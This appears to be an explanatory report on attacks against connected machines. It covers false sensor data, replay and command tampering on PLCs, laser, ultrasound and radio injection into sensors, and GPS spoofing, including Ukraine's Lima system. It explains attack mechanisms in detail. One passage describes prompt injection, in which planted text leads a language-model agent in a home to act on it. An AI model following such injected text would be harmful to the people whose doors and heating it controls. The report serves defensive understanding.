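# How false sensor data and altered commands make connected machines do harm: homes, vehicles, cities and military bases

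## Machines that sense, decide and act

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers measure and control. Examples include heating plants, cars, traffic signals and the pumps that supply a military base with water. A household thermostat is one of the smallest. Suppose a room is at 12 degrees and its thermostat is set to 20. If the thermostat receives a false reading of 22, it leaves the heating off and the room stays cold, even though the device is working as designed.

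A thermostat works by a control loop, a repeating cycle of measuring, deciding and acting. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, sets out the parts of such a loop. The process is the thing under control, here the air in the room. A sensor measures some property of the process and sends the measurement to the controller, often over a network. The controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the value it has to hold, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, a motor, a brake or, in this case, the boiler's switch, carries out the command. People monitor and adjust the loop through an operator display, which official documents call an HMI or SCADA display. At home this is a small screen on the wall, but in a waterworks it may fill a control room.

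Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that run physical processes, as opposed to office IT. In a factory or pumping station, the thermostat's job is usually done by a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators. A control loop there may repeat every few milliseconds or every few minutes, so people take little part in its individual decisions. In some systems NIST describes, a value from one loop determines the setpoint of the next. A single false reading can therefore disturb equipment whose own sensors are working correctly.

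A little algebra shows what a false reading does. In *Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2017), an attack is a term added to a signal on its way through the loop:

$$\bar{y}_k = y_k + \delta^y_k, \qquad \bar{u}_k = u_k + \delta^u_k$$

Here $y_k$ is the measurement at step $k$ and $u_k$ is the command that the controller computes. The barred symbols stand for what arrives at the other end, and the $\delta$ terms for what the attacker has added. Suppose every reading from the cold room arrives 8 degrees too high. The controller, working as designed, brings the reading to 20, which leaves the room at 12. In general, a controller that holds its reading at a setpoint $r$ will hold the process at $r - \delta^y$. A reading stuck at 22 is worse because it no longer depends on the room's temperature. The heating never comes on, and the room cools towards the outside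 temperature.

In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues interfered with an infant incubator's temperature sensor from a distance, without altering the incubator's hardware or software. Responding to the false readings, the incubator's own control system heated the cabin to 38.5°C or cooled it to 29°C, either of which can endanger a newborn. The automatic temperature alarms stayed silent.

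### Four places to interfere

An attacker can interfere with the physical signal that reaches the sensor, with the data in transit, with the controller's program or commands, or with the operator display.

The physical signal is the hardest of these to protect, because a sensor has to be open to the world to measure it. Panoff, Dutta and colleagues, in *On Sensor Security in the Era of IoT and CPS*, call sensors "edge nodes" because they form the border between a system and everything outside it. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. The simplest version needs no electronics. Someone warms the air beside the thermostat, and the sensor correctly measures a temperature that no longer represents the house. Encrypting the sensor's messages would not help, because the reading is already misleading when the sensor produces it.

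Jamming drowns out a signal so that the receiver gets no usable reading. If radio noise cut off a wireless thermometer in the bedroom, the thermostat would do whatever its designer chose for that case, such as keeping the last value or shutting down. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2019) distinguishes denial-of-service attacks, which stop a signal, from deception attacks, which alter it. The distinction matters in practice because a plausible false reading may be harder to notice than a missing one.

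In a false data injection attack, the attacker changes a sensor's reading on its way to the controller. For example, a thermometer correctly measures 12 degrees, but the controller receives 22. In January 2024, an attack of this general kind left apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, without heating. A replay attack uses real but old data. The attacker records the readings of a comfortable evening and plays them back on a freezing night, so the controller and the householder see 20 degrees while the boiler stays off. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) describes a version in which the attacker also sends harmful commands during the playback. The attack requires no knowledge of how the system works. According to *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, some subtler attacks, which use a system's own dynamics to keep their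 effects out of the measurements, require almost complete knowledge of the system.

Researchers use these terms differently. Panoff and colleagues note that newcomers often cannot tell spoofing from false data injection, and *A Data-Driven Framework for Online Mitigation of False Data Injection Signals* (2025) uses "false data injection" for altered control signals as well. In this report, spoofing means deceiving the sensor itself, false data injection means changing a measurement after the sensor has taken it, and command tampering means interfering with instructions.

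In command tampering, the sensor reading stays correct but the machine's response to it is changed. The thermostat reads 12 degrees and sends the order to heat, but the boiler receives an order to stay off. An attacker may also change the setpoint to 5 degrees, or rewrite the program that compares the reading with the setpoint. *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems* (2021) covers all of these attacks, as well as impersonation, in which an attacker sends false commands alongside the controller's genuine ones. Attackers have changed the program in real plants. At one American site, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), intruders loaded a PLC with a project file, which holds the controller's program. The file kept the logic that downstream equipment relied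 on, but added instructions that overrode the ones responsible for safe operating limits. A controller altered in this way can appear normal because most of its program still works as intended.

An attacker can falsify a display to deceive the person reading it, either to hide unauthorised changes or, according to NIST, which lists both purposes, to provoke operators into a harmful action. A wall screen that shows 20 degrees in a cold house hides a change. If it shows 30, the householder may turn the heating off by hand, so the attacker does not need to touch the controller. Such deception matters most in monitoring systems, where sensors have no direct connection to any actuator and a person decides what to do.

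Larger systems seldom depend on one reading. A car may use sensor fusion, which combines data from cameras, radar and satellite navigation (GNSS, which includes GPS) into a single estimate of its position and surroundings. Power grids use a state estimator, software that works out the condition of the whole system from many imperfect measurements. Such software can also calculate a residual, the gap between a measurement and the value predicted by the system's model, and raise an alarm when the gap is too wide. A stealthy attack keeps the residual below the alarm threshold. Some machines also have a safety interlock, an independent mechanism that stops the machine at a fixed physical limit, regardless of the controller's commands. A boiler's overheating cut-out, for example, would prevent a scalding but would not help in the cold room, where the harm comes from a boiler that never starts.

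### Fixed logic, learned models and language-model agents

How much a false input can affect a machine's actions depends on how the machine makes decisions. The simplest machines follow fixed logic, such as switching the heating on if the reading is below 19.5 degrees. Most PLC programs and many safety systems work this way. Their response depends only on the readings, the setpoint and the integrity of the program. A given reading produces the same response each time, so an engineer can check the rule in advance, and an attacker who learns the rule can predict the response.

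Machine-learning systems derive their behaviour from data. A learning thermostat might predict from past weeks when the household will come home, and a car's vision software might label a shape in the road as a pedestrian. These systems need accurate sensors, sound training data, and present conditions that resemble those in the training data. Attackers can exploit this dependence with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a model to misclassify them. Panoff and colleagues put these in a separate category, and a doctored road sign shows why. The camera records the sign accurately and the image arrives unaltered, but the model misclassifies it, so a check on whether the sensor data is genuine would not detect the attack.

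A language-model agent is software that uses a large language model to process information, choose actions and carry them out. In a home, such an agent might read the family's messages and set the thermostat to suit their plans. It therefore depends on text, some of it written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in data that the model reads, and the model obeys it as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives both instructions and data as words and may confuse them. A false temperature reading can mislead an ordinary thermostat, but the thermostat cannot mistake it for an instruction to unlock the door.

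The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, two other US agencies and partners from six more countries treat prompt injection as a risk to industrial plants too. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists physical safety among the things such attacks may affect. It also advises against using language models for safety decisions, because they can produce plausible falsehoods even without an attacker.

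### Where AI sits in a plant

The same guidance maps current and potential uses of AI onto the Purdue model, a long-established scheme that sorts a plant's equipment into levels, from the machinery up to the business offices.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or to identify significant deviations |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
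| 2 | Operator displays and supervision of a single process | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, with its stored records | Forecasts of maintenance needs and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and agents for office workflow; analysis of plant data |

Predictive machine learning typically belongs at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Most of the uses in the table are advisory. For example, a model flags a worn bearing and a person decides what to do. A false reading at level 0 can still corrupt the advice, but someone has a chance to question it before anything moves. A model inside a level 1 controller, however, is next to the actuators and may act before anyone has checked.

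These examples show typical practice, not a full count of what plants have installed. The boundary is also moving. CISA expects equipment makers to sell more devices with built-in AI that can design and change how equipment is controlled, and some OT products with AI already need an internet connection to work. Homes never had these layers. A home assistant that reads messages from outside may be able to control the heating or the front door with no operator in between.

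### What homes, vehicles, cities and bases have in common

The possible effects of an attack differ greatly between homes, vehicles, cities and military bases, but their machines developed in a similar way. Manufacturers added computers and network connections to physical equipment that had once worked in isolation. NIST describes this change in operational technology (OT), which includes building automation, transport systems and door access as well as factories. The connections allowed remote maintenance and central monitoring, but they also removed much of the isolation that had protected the older equipment. Wireless links exposed it to people who are nearby but have no physical access.

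Controllers may also stay in service for decades, while an office replaces its laptops every few years. Many older controllers use communication methods that lack authentication, so a device cannot verify who sent a message, and that do not check whether the message was altered on the way. CISA warned that attackers can therefore impersonate a device or modify a message on its way to one, the trade publication MeriTalk reported in February 2026. Secure versions have existed for more than twenty years, but owners have been slow to adopt them. Cars can have a similar problem when their control units share one internal network, because a unit that accepts any correctly formatted message will also accept a forged one.

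Remote access lets a distant attacker exploit a local weakness. In a July 2026 bulletin, CISA (2026) described attacks on internet-accessible PLCs in water systems. Some were reachable through cellular modems that operators, vendors or installers had fitted and perhaps never documented. Intruders changed passwords and locked the operators out. Some communities had to boil their water, and some utilities ran their equipment by hand for extended periods. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 exposed systems under attack in July alone. Much of the affected equipment had default passwords or none, according to Greig (2026) in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*.

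US civilian agencies occupy more than 8,000 government buildings with networked heating, power, water and door systems. Greig cites a government audit that found only 7 of 22 agencies had fully met the requirement to list their connected devices. Part of the problem is that a facilities team usually manages the chillers and badge readers while the IT department manages the network, so each may assume that the other is looking after security.

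### Stolen data and altered data

Weak protection exposes a system to breaches of confidentiality, in which someone sees data they should not see, and breaches of integrity, in which someone changes it. A burglar who obtains a thermostat's records may be able to tell from the pattern of heating when the house is empty. This is a serious loss of privacy, but the heating still works correctly. To make the room go cold, an attacker would have to alter a reading, a command or the program.

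In *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*, Yu, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) similarly distinguish information leakage, in which an attacker learns from a system's signals, from signal injection, in which the attacker gives the system false information about its surroundings. This difference also explains why OT engineers usually rank integrity and availability (whether readings and controls are there when needed) ahead of confidentiality, with safety above all three. Jamming is an attack on availability. It can leave a machine without the reading it needs, but it does not by itself supply a false one.

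Attackers can use stolen data to prepare for sabotage. In the PLC attacks that the FBI and its partner agencies described in 2026, the intruders first copied project files from the controllers while the machinery ran as before. They then changed and deleted parts of the logic and manipulated the data on operator displays. The changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning to staff.

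## Physical signals that produce false sensor readings

A sensor converts a physical quantity, such as heat, motion or sound, into a voltage and then into a number. An attacker who can disturb the voltage does not need to break into any software, because the sensor will send the false number to the controller as it would any other reading.

Most sensors share four parts, which Yu and colleagues describe in their survey. A transducer responds to the physical quantity and produces a small voltage. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, a filter removes unwanted frequencies, and an analog-to-digital converter samples the result, usually at regular intervals, and outputs each sample as a number. Ideally the transducer's voltage is proportional to the quantity:

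$$v(t) = \alpha \, s(t)$$

Here $s$ is the quantity being measured, $v$ is the voltage and $\alpha$ is the sensor's sensitivity. Real components follow such rules only within limits. Outside those limits, an unwanted signal can produce a reading that looks valid.

### From a vibration to a number

The accelerometer in a phone contains a microscopic mass on springs. When the phone accelerates, the mass shifts, and the chip converts the shift into a voltage. Sound also pushes on the mass. Most tones barely move it, but a tone at its resonant frequency, the rate at which it naturally vibrates, makes it swing widely. In 2017, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT*, shook an accelerometer on a vibrating platform while playing such a tone nearby. The output was the true motion plus a false one:

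$$\hat{s}(t) = s(t) + A\cos(2\pi F t + \phi)$$

$A$ is the strength of the disturbance, $F$ is its frequency and $\phi$ is its timing. The voltage alone doesn't show which part of it came from real movement.

The amplifier can make matters worse. If the vibration exceeds the range it can handle, it flattens the peaks, an effect called clipping. When it flattens the tops more than the bottoms, the average is no longer zero, and a symmetrical vibration acquires a constant offset. Amplifiers also add a small term proportional to the square of their input, which mixes frequencies together. For two tones $f_1$ and $f_2$, the square contains the product

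$$2\cos(2\pi f_1 t)\cos(2\pi f_2 t) = \cos(2\pi (f_1-f_2)t) + \cos(2\pi (f_1+f_2)t)$$

Two tones at 30,000 and 31,000 Hz are too high for people to hear, but inside a microphone's circuitry they can produce a third tone at 1,000 Hz, well within the range of speech.

The filter should remove signals that change faster than the sensor needs to measure. No real filter has a perfectly sharp cut-off, so a strong vibration just above the limit still gets through, but weakened. A constant offset passes through completely. If an amplifier clips the vibration before it reaches the filter, the clipping can create such an offset, and even a good filter will then remove the vibration but leave a steady, false reading.

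The last step is sampling. Suppose a gyroscope, which measures how fast a device is turning, takes 1,000 readings a second while sound makes its sensing mass vibrate at 20,050 Hz. Between one reading and the next, the mass completes 20.05 cycles. The 20 whole cycles leave no trace, because each returns the mass to where it started. The readings show only the extra twentieth of a cycle. After 20 readings, or a fiftieth of a second, these twentieths add up to one full cycle, so the numbers trace a vibration of 50 Hz:

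$$20{,}050 - 20 \times 1{,}000 = 50$$

This effect is called aliasing. A gyroscope lying still on a table would report that it was rocking back and forth 50 times a second. To record the real vibration, the converter would need to take more than 40,100 readings a second, twice the vibration's frequency. If the vibration were at exactly 20,000 Hz, every reading would measure the mass at the same point in its cycle, and the gyroscope could report a steady turn. A similarly affected accelerometer would report a constant acceleration.

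A steady false reading is hard to maintain because even a small drift in the sensor's sampling rate changes it. *Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) gives the relationship as $F = nF_S + \varepsilon$, where $F$ is the frequency of the injected signal, $F_S$ is the sampling rate, $n$ is a whole number and $\varepsilon$ is the frequency that appears in the readings. If $F$ stays fixed, any drift in the sampling rate changes $\varepsilon$ by $n$ times as much. For example, if $n$ is 20 and the converter speeds up from 1,000 to 1,000.1 readings a second, the false vibration falls from 50 Hz to 48 Hz.

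### Out-of-range and cross-field signals

Sensor researchers call such effects out-of-band because the signal lies outside what the sensor is meant to measure. Warming the air beside a thermostat, by contrast, is in-band. In *SoK*, a review for the NDSS 2026 security conference, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) divide out-of-band vulnerabilities into two categories. An out-of-range signal is the kind of energy the sensor is meant to measure, but at a strength or frequency outside its intended range, such as ultrasound reaching a microphone. A cross-field signal is a different kind of energy, such as light reaching a microphone.

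The review sorts energy into seven forms: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. It arranges every possible conversion from one form to another in a seven-by-seven grid. A sensor is vulnerable if some chain of these conversions turns a signal the attacker can send into an electrical one. For instance, light can warm a microphone's membrane and make it move, which produces a voltage.

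Xiao and colleagues' main table sorts 62 papers into 23 groups by signal, sensor and mechanism. The sensors include microphones, motion and pressure sensors, thermometers, cameras and touchscreens, and the table covers eavesdropping as well as false readings. Sensors come in more than 350 categories, so many combinations remain untested. No attack in the review uses heat as a cross-field signal, because heat is hard to send over a distance and changes a component's temperature slowly.

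The causes are mostly imperfections that engineers tolerate because they do little harm in normal use. Manufacturers test a sensor's accuracy with the signals it is supposed to measure, so its datasheet seldom mentions its response to anything else. Standard tests for electromagnetic interference cover only certain frequencies. The review compares 15 kinds of defence, from better amplifiers to extra sensors, and concludes that designers cannot remove every imperfection and should concentrate on those an attacker could exploit.

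### Light and ultrasound in microphones

A smart speaker's microphone has a thin membrane that flexes with sound and a small chip that turns the movement into a voltage. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found that both parts also respond to light. They pointed a laser at the microphone and varied its brightness to match a recorded voice, and the device recognised a command that nobody had spoken. To find the cause, they opened a microphone and covered its chip with opaque resin. Light aimed at the chip then had no effect, but light aimed at the membrane still produced a signal, probably by making the membrane vibrate.

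The researchers tested 17 voice-controlled products and found all of them vulnerable at close range. To count as vulnerable, a device normally had to recognise four different commands correctly in three consecutive attempts. With a beam no stronger than a legal laser pointer's, two smart speakers still met this standard at 110 metres, the full length of the corridor. The phones and the tablet needed a stronger beam, and their maximum range was between 5 and 20 metres. In a more realistic trial, a speaker on a fourth-floor windowsill responded to a beam sent through closed double glazing from a tower 75 metres away. If the owner has linked the speaker to a garage door, a command sent this way can open the door.

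An attack's success rate can drop sharply with distance. One small speaker recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

Later work supports the basic effect. Xiao and colleagues list three more papers on lasers and microphones, including one from 2024 in which a different team attacked devices that have several microphones. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) treats the effect as established and detects the laser by the traces it leaves in a recording.

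Ultrasound affects the same microphones through a different mechanism, the mixing of frequencies in their circuits. In *DolphinAttack*, a 2017 experiment that Panoff and colleagues describe, inaudible commands worked more than 80% of the time against 75 decibels of background noise. Early attacks of this kind had a range of less than two metres, according to Sugawara and colleagues. By 2019, researchers had extended the range to about 20 metres. However, a louder ultrasonic source starts to produce audible sound, which can reveal the attack.

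### Sound in accelerometers and gyroscopes

Trippel and colleagues tested two samples each of 20 accelerometer models by playing sound at them from a loudspeaker 10 centimetres away in a soundproofed chamber. Fifteen models (75%) gave fluctuating false readings that an attacker could steady through aliasing, and 13 (65%) gave constant false readings because their amplifiers clipped the signal. The two samples of each model behaved alike, so an attacker could buy the same device and study it before approaching the target.

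The researchers then shaped the false readings to spell "WALNUT" when graphed. On digital accelerometers, control through aliasing lasted only one or two seconds because the sampling was irregular, but control through the amplifier had no such limit. The researchers also made a fitness tracker record 3,000 steps an hour that nobody had taken.

Sound can make a gyroscope register false motion, but the error cancels out if it is equal in both directions, because software adds up the readings to work out which way a device is facing. Tu and colleagues made the false motion stronger in one direction, so the error accumulated. A stationary phone registered a turn of 1,008 degrees, nearly three full circles, in about 25 seconds. Sound affected 23 of the 25 products they tested, and they could control 17 of them to some degree. A self-balancing scooter, held with its wheels off the ground, ran its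 motor in response to false tilt readings.

The longest distance at which the sound had an observable effect in these tests was 7.8 metres, for a small robot. But deliberate control generally required the loudspeaker to be at a half or a third of the maximum distance.

In *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (2024), Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues recorded the false readings that sound produced in real motion sensors and fed them into simulated vehicles. A drone running the open-source flight software PX4 crashed after they corrupted one of its motion-sensing units. Drones with two or three units running ArduPilot, a similar program, did not crash, because the software switched to a unit that the sound had not disturbed. A ground vehicle was unaffected because it relies much less on these sensors to steer.

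### Radio waves in thermometers and touchscreens

Any wire can act as an antenna, and in the incubator experiment in *Trick or Heat?*, the wiring in front of the temperature sensor's amplifier picked up a radio signal. The amplifier turned the signal's rapid oscillation into a constant voltage, which the incubator treated as a change in temperature. Xiao and colleagues put the range of this attack at more than 10 metres, but its equipment cost over $10,000 and needed a fixed installation. They list no other radio attack on temperature sensors, so this result has less support than those for lasers or sound.

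A touchscreen detects a finger by the small electrical change the finger causes. An electromagnetic field can cause a similar change, which the phone registers as a touch. At least three groups of researchers have produced false touches by radio, though only from within a metre. Others sent the signal through a charging cable and reached several metres. The review gives the range of these attacks but does not assess how often any of them succeed.

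### Why encryption does not help

A sensor can encrypt its readings, or sign them with a code that lets the controller check where they came from and whether anyone has altered them. Both happen after the converter has turned the sensor's voltage into a number. If a laser or a loudspeaker has already changed that voltage, the sensor encrypts or signs a false value. A signed value still passes the controller's check, because it came from the right sensor and was not altered on the way.

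Signing sensor readings helps against false data injection, because an altered reading would no longer match its signature. But to guard against a false voltage, a designer has to protect the circuit that produces it or compare the reading with other evidence.

### Protecting the sensor itself

Shielding keeps unwanted signals out. Some manufacturers already cover the chip in their microphones with opaque resin, which blocks part of the laser effect, and sound-absorbing material can protect an accelerometer. But the added material takes up space, and a microphone has to remain open to sound. Kim and colleagues note that completely enclosing a drone's flight controller to block radio interference could make it overheat.

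Better circuits address the causes directly. Trippel and colleagues recommend amplifiers that can handle a resonating mass without clipping, and filters that cut off well below the resonant frequency. These changes must be made when the sensor is designed, so they cannot protect devices already in use. Xiao and colleagues rate improved filters as highly effective but say they require a lot of expertise and upkeep. In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) cite work suggesting that low-pass filters are ineffective against sound. The two views are compatible if the amplifier is the weak point, because a filter placed after it cannot remove a constant offset.

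Randomised sampling takes readings at slightly irregular moments. In the 20,000 Hz example, the readings would no longer catch the mass at the same point each time. They would scatter above and below the true value, and averaging would cancel much of the error. Trippel and colleagues also propose taking readings in pairs, half a vibration apart:

$$\cos\theta + \cos(\theta + \pi) = 0$$

The false parts of the two readings cancel, but real motion remains because it changes much more slowly. Either method needs only new software if the software can control when the sensor takes its readings. Neither method removes the offset that a clipping amplifier produces, because that offset is in every reading.

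Active probing suits sensors that emit a signal and measure its reflection, as radar does. The sensor varies its pulses unpredictably and rejects echoes that do not match. It can also stop transmitting at random moments, and any echo that arrives during a pause must be false. This requires extra control circuitry and briefly interrupts measurement. A microphone or thermometer emits nothing, so it has no echo to check. Such sensors can instead use a dummy circuit that picks up radio interference but does not respond to the quantity the sensor measures. If the dummy shows a signal, the real reading is suspect.

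Comparing readings from several sensors can also help. Speech reaches every microphone in a smart speaker, but a narrow laser beam may strike only one. The speakers that Sugawara and colleagues tested did not compare the signals from their microphones. Extra sensors cost more, and the 2024 laser attack on devices with several microphones suggests a simple comparison may not be enough. Xiao and colleagues propose building several transducers with different resonant frequencies into one accelerometer, so that a single tone would leave at least one of them undisturbed.

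### Attacks outside the laboratory

Developers of drone software told Kim and colleagues that they did not consider these attacks a real threat, because multiple sensors and well-tuned filters would defeat them. Much of the evidence supports their doubts. Trippel and colleagues tested their attack from 10 centimetres away, and the laser attack needs a clear line of sight and careful aim. Many attacks also depend on knowing the exact model of sensor. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tend to choose conditions that favour success.

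Kim and colleagues tested the objection by trying to reproduce 12 attacks on the motion sensors, satellite navigation and cameras of drones and other robotic vehicles. Six failed at first. After they identified the conditions each attack needed and adjusted its strength and timing, 11 of the 12 worked, partly in simulation. They then examined 30,059 logs from real vehicles and found that, on average, 57% of the configurations met the conditions.

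That percentage overstates the present danger. Half of the 12 attacks were worst-case versions that assumed abilities nobody had demonstrated, such as disturbing every motion sensor at once. None of the recorded ArduPilot configurations met the conditions for a crash under the acoustic attack as researchers had performed it, but 64% did under the worst-case version. Those figures are rough because only 101 of the logs came from ArduPilot users. The study also counted whether a vehicle's configuration would permit an attack, without accounting for how hard it is to keep a loudspeaker aimed at a moving drone.

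The objection is weaker for equipment that stays in one place, such as a speaker on a windowsill, because an attacker has time to aim and try again. Some attacks also don't require the attacker to be nearby. Trippel and colleagues played a specially made music file through a phone's own loudspeaker while the phone's accelerometer was being used to steer a toy car. The sound caused false accelerometer readings, which let the researchers control the car.

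## False satellite positions in drones, aircraft and ships

A loudspeaker has to be within a few metres of an accelerometer to control its readings, but a false satellite signal can mislead receivers across a whole city because phones, cars, aircraft and missiles all depend on the same faint transmissions.

A navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the exact time at which each part of its signal left. The signal travels at the speed of light, so a receiver can work out the distance from the delay. From a GPS satellite directly overhead, about 20,000 kilometres up, the signal takes roughly 67 milliseconds to arrive. Tiny errors in this delay matter. In one microsecond, a millionth of a second, light travels

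$$299{,}792{,}458 \times 0.000001 \approx 300 \text{ metres}$$

If a receiver mismeasures the delay of a satellite's signal by one microsecond, it miscalculates its distance from that satellite by 300 metres.

A phone's clock is nowhere near that accurate, so the receiver treats the clock's error as one more unknown to solve for. For each satellite $i$, the measured range is

$$\rho_i = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{s}_i \rVert + c\,b$$

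where $\mathbf{x}$ is the receiver's position, $\mathbf{s}_i$ is the satellite's, $c$ is the speed of light and $b$ is the clock error. A position has three coordinates, and the clock error makes a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. The same calculation corrects the clock, which is why phone networks and power grids take their time from satellites.

False signals can corrupt the receiver's calculated position or time. If they add one microsecond to every delay, the position stays the same but the clock is wrong by a microsecond. If they add a different delay for each satellite, the calculated position changes. The receiver cannot detect the false ranges from the equations alone if they agree with one another.

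### Lost positions and wrong positions

Satellite signals are easy to imitate because they are weak when they reach the ground and most of their specifications are public, according to the European Space Agency's *Satnav test on remote island lab* (2023). For most of their history, the open civil signals also carried no proof of origin. A nearby transmitter can easily overpower a satellite's signal, and a receiver that checks only the format will accept a well-made copy.

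ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) uses the blue dot on a phone's map to explain jamming and spoofing. Jamming makes the dot disappear, while spoofing shows it in the wrong place. In a related attack called meaconing, someone captures real satellite signals and rebroadcasts them, so nearby receivers calculate the wrong place or time.

*Jammertest* (2026), a paper by the organisers of a Norwegian test week, distinguishes two kinds of spoofing with false satellite signals. In incoherent spoofing, the receiver suddenly picks up different satellites in different combinations. In coherent spoofing, the false signals line up with the real ones, so they look like a continuation of them with a very slight shift. This kind is harder to detect because it causes no sudden change.

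Jamming can still be dangerous. The U.S. Department of the Interior's safety bulletin *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) warns that a drone may lose its geofencing (the software boundary that keeps it out of forbidden areas), its obstacle avoidance and its ability to return home. But a missing signal is easy to notice, and a pilot or computer can switch to another way to navigate. After a successful spoofing attack, the machine has a position that looks valid, so it may never use its backup.

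### How an autopilot follows a false position

An autopilot is a control loop whose setpoint is a route. Suppose a drone has to fly due north along a straight line, and a false signal makes its reported position shift east by one metre every second. The autopilot corrects for the apparent drift by steering west. The drone was not really drifting, so the correction carries it west of the line.

After five minutes, the reported position is 300 metres east of the drone's true position, and the drone is 300 metres west of its route. The operator's map shows it on course, just as the thermostat in the cold room showed 20 degrees.

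The result depends on the drone's task. Harrison (2026), in *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*, gives the example of a drone searching a ridge for a missing hiker. A false position makes it change course into the next valley, and the rescuers lose time looking in the wrong place. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) reports a real case, in which spoofing interfered with drones that US Customs and Border Protection was flying near the Mexican border.

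### A controlled demonstration in Norway

Broadcasting on satellite navigation frequencies is illegal almost everywhere, so engineers rarely get to test equipment against false signals outdoors. One exception is Jammertest, a week each September when Norwegian authorities jam and spoof receivers on the Arctic island of Andøya, where mountains shield the mainland from the transmissions.

In the 2024 exercise, a rescue helicopter and a small aeroplane flew over the island while the organisers broadcast false signals. TechSpot reported in 2026 that tracking screens showed the helicopter making tight, overlapping turns and the plane tracing sharp, unnatural patterns. The false signals replaced the aircraft's reported tracks but did not take either aircraft off course, because the pilots were not following the false positions.

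At the same event, Harald Hauglin of the Norwegian Metrology Service and his team tested a slower form of spoofing. They raised the strength of a false signal over about 40 minutes, and the reported position of the test site moved off the island into the Norwegian Sea. They also compared a clock that took its time from the affected signals with a reference clock that received its time by optical fibre from outside the test area. The position error was obvious on a map, but the team needed the reference clock to measure the timing error. An operator without a reference clock might pass the wrong time on to a whole network.

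In 2025, the Norwegian Air Ambulance Foundation brought a research helicopter to the exercise. *The invisible war*, from Norway's defence research institute FFI, reports that equipment on board recorded how the instruments responded to jamming. The researchers want to use the data to build a tool that warns pilots of jamming.

### Ukraine's Lima system

Ukraine uses false positions as an air defence. Its Lima system, made by Cascade Systems, consists of powerful antennas around Kyiv, according to Il Post's *Il sistema ucraino che fa credere a droni e missili russi* (2026). Operators switch it on during an attack, and receivers in the area may then calculate their position as Lima, Peru, more than 12,000 kilometres away. Smaller shifts can be enough. In Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones*, a commander who goes by Alkhimyk, "the Alchemist", described moving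 a missile's coordinates by several kilometres so that it falls in a field.

Many Russian weapons can also navigate by tracking their own movement or by recognising the ground, but they default to satellite navigation when it is available, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem*. Spoofing therefore has an advantage over jamming, because a weapon that still receives a plausible position is less likely to switch to its backup. Lima both jams and spoofs. Alkhimyk says it also sends a third type of signal, which leaves a receiver with incorrect satellite data even after the weapon has flown out of range. It is therefore not possible to tell which of these methods diverted a missile from the diversion alone.

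Hubina (2026), in *Ukrainian electronic warfare system Lima has downed 26 Kinzhal missiles*, reports the claims of Lima's manufacturer, Cascade, that the system diverted more than 10,000 drones and 33 cruise missiles and brought down 26 Kinzhal hypersonic missiles in the first three months of 2026. Alkhimyk says that only one of 59 Kinzhals got through while the system was active. Maksym Skoretsky, head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's land forces, gave Kyiv Independent the same figure. Both men serve in the forces that use Lima, so neither is an independent source.

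There is less evidence for individual cases. Cascade supplied a video of a Kinzhal dropping in a rural area, and Alkhimyk supplied one of a crash site in an empty field. Ukraine's air force counted 86 Kinzhals fired in the four years to 24 February 2026. The 58 claimed successes would equal about two-thirds of that number, although some came after the count ended. EurAsian Times reports mixed responses to the missile claims, and Il Post notes that international media have not independently verified them. The claims about drones are easier to believe because a slow drone spends much longer within range of the antennas than a missile does, and a small steering error has more time to build up.

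When two New York Times journalists went to visit the antennas in November 2026, the navigation system in their guide's car placed it in Peru. RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They're in Peru* (2026) excerpts their article with a warning that governments sometimes spread misinformation in wartime. Taxi apps in Kyiv have planned routes across Europe and South America for trips within the city, and many residents have gone back to paper maps. These side effects confirm that Lima can give ordinary receivers a false position, but they don't show how well it works against a missile with a specialised antenna.

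### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

Lithuania says Russia has used spoofing to send Ukrainian attack drones into NATO airspace. In May 2026 Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of the country's communications regulator, said Russia had increased the number of its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast, from three in early 2025 to 36. He put their range at up to 450 kilometres but did not explain how it was measured, according to Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026). The Russian government has repeatedly denied interfering with navigation in Europe.

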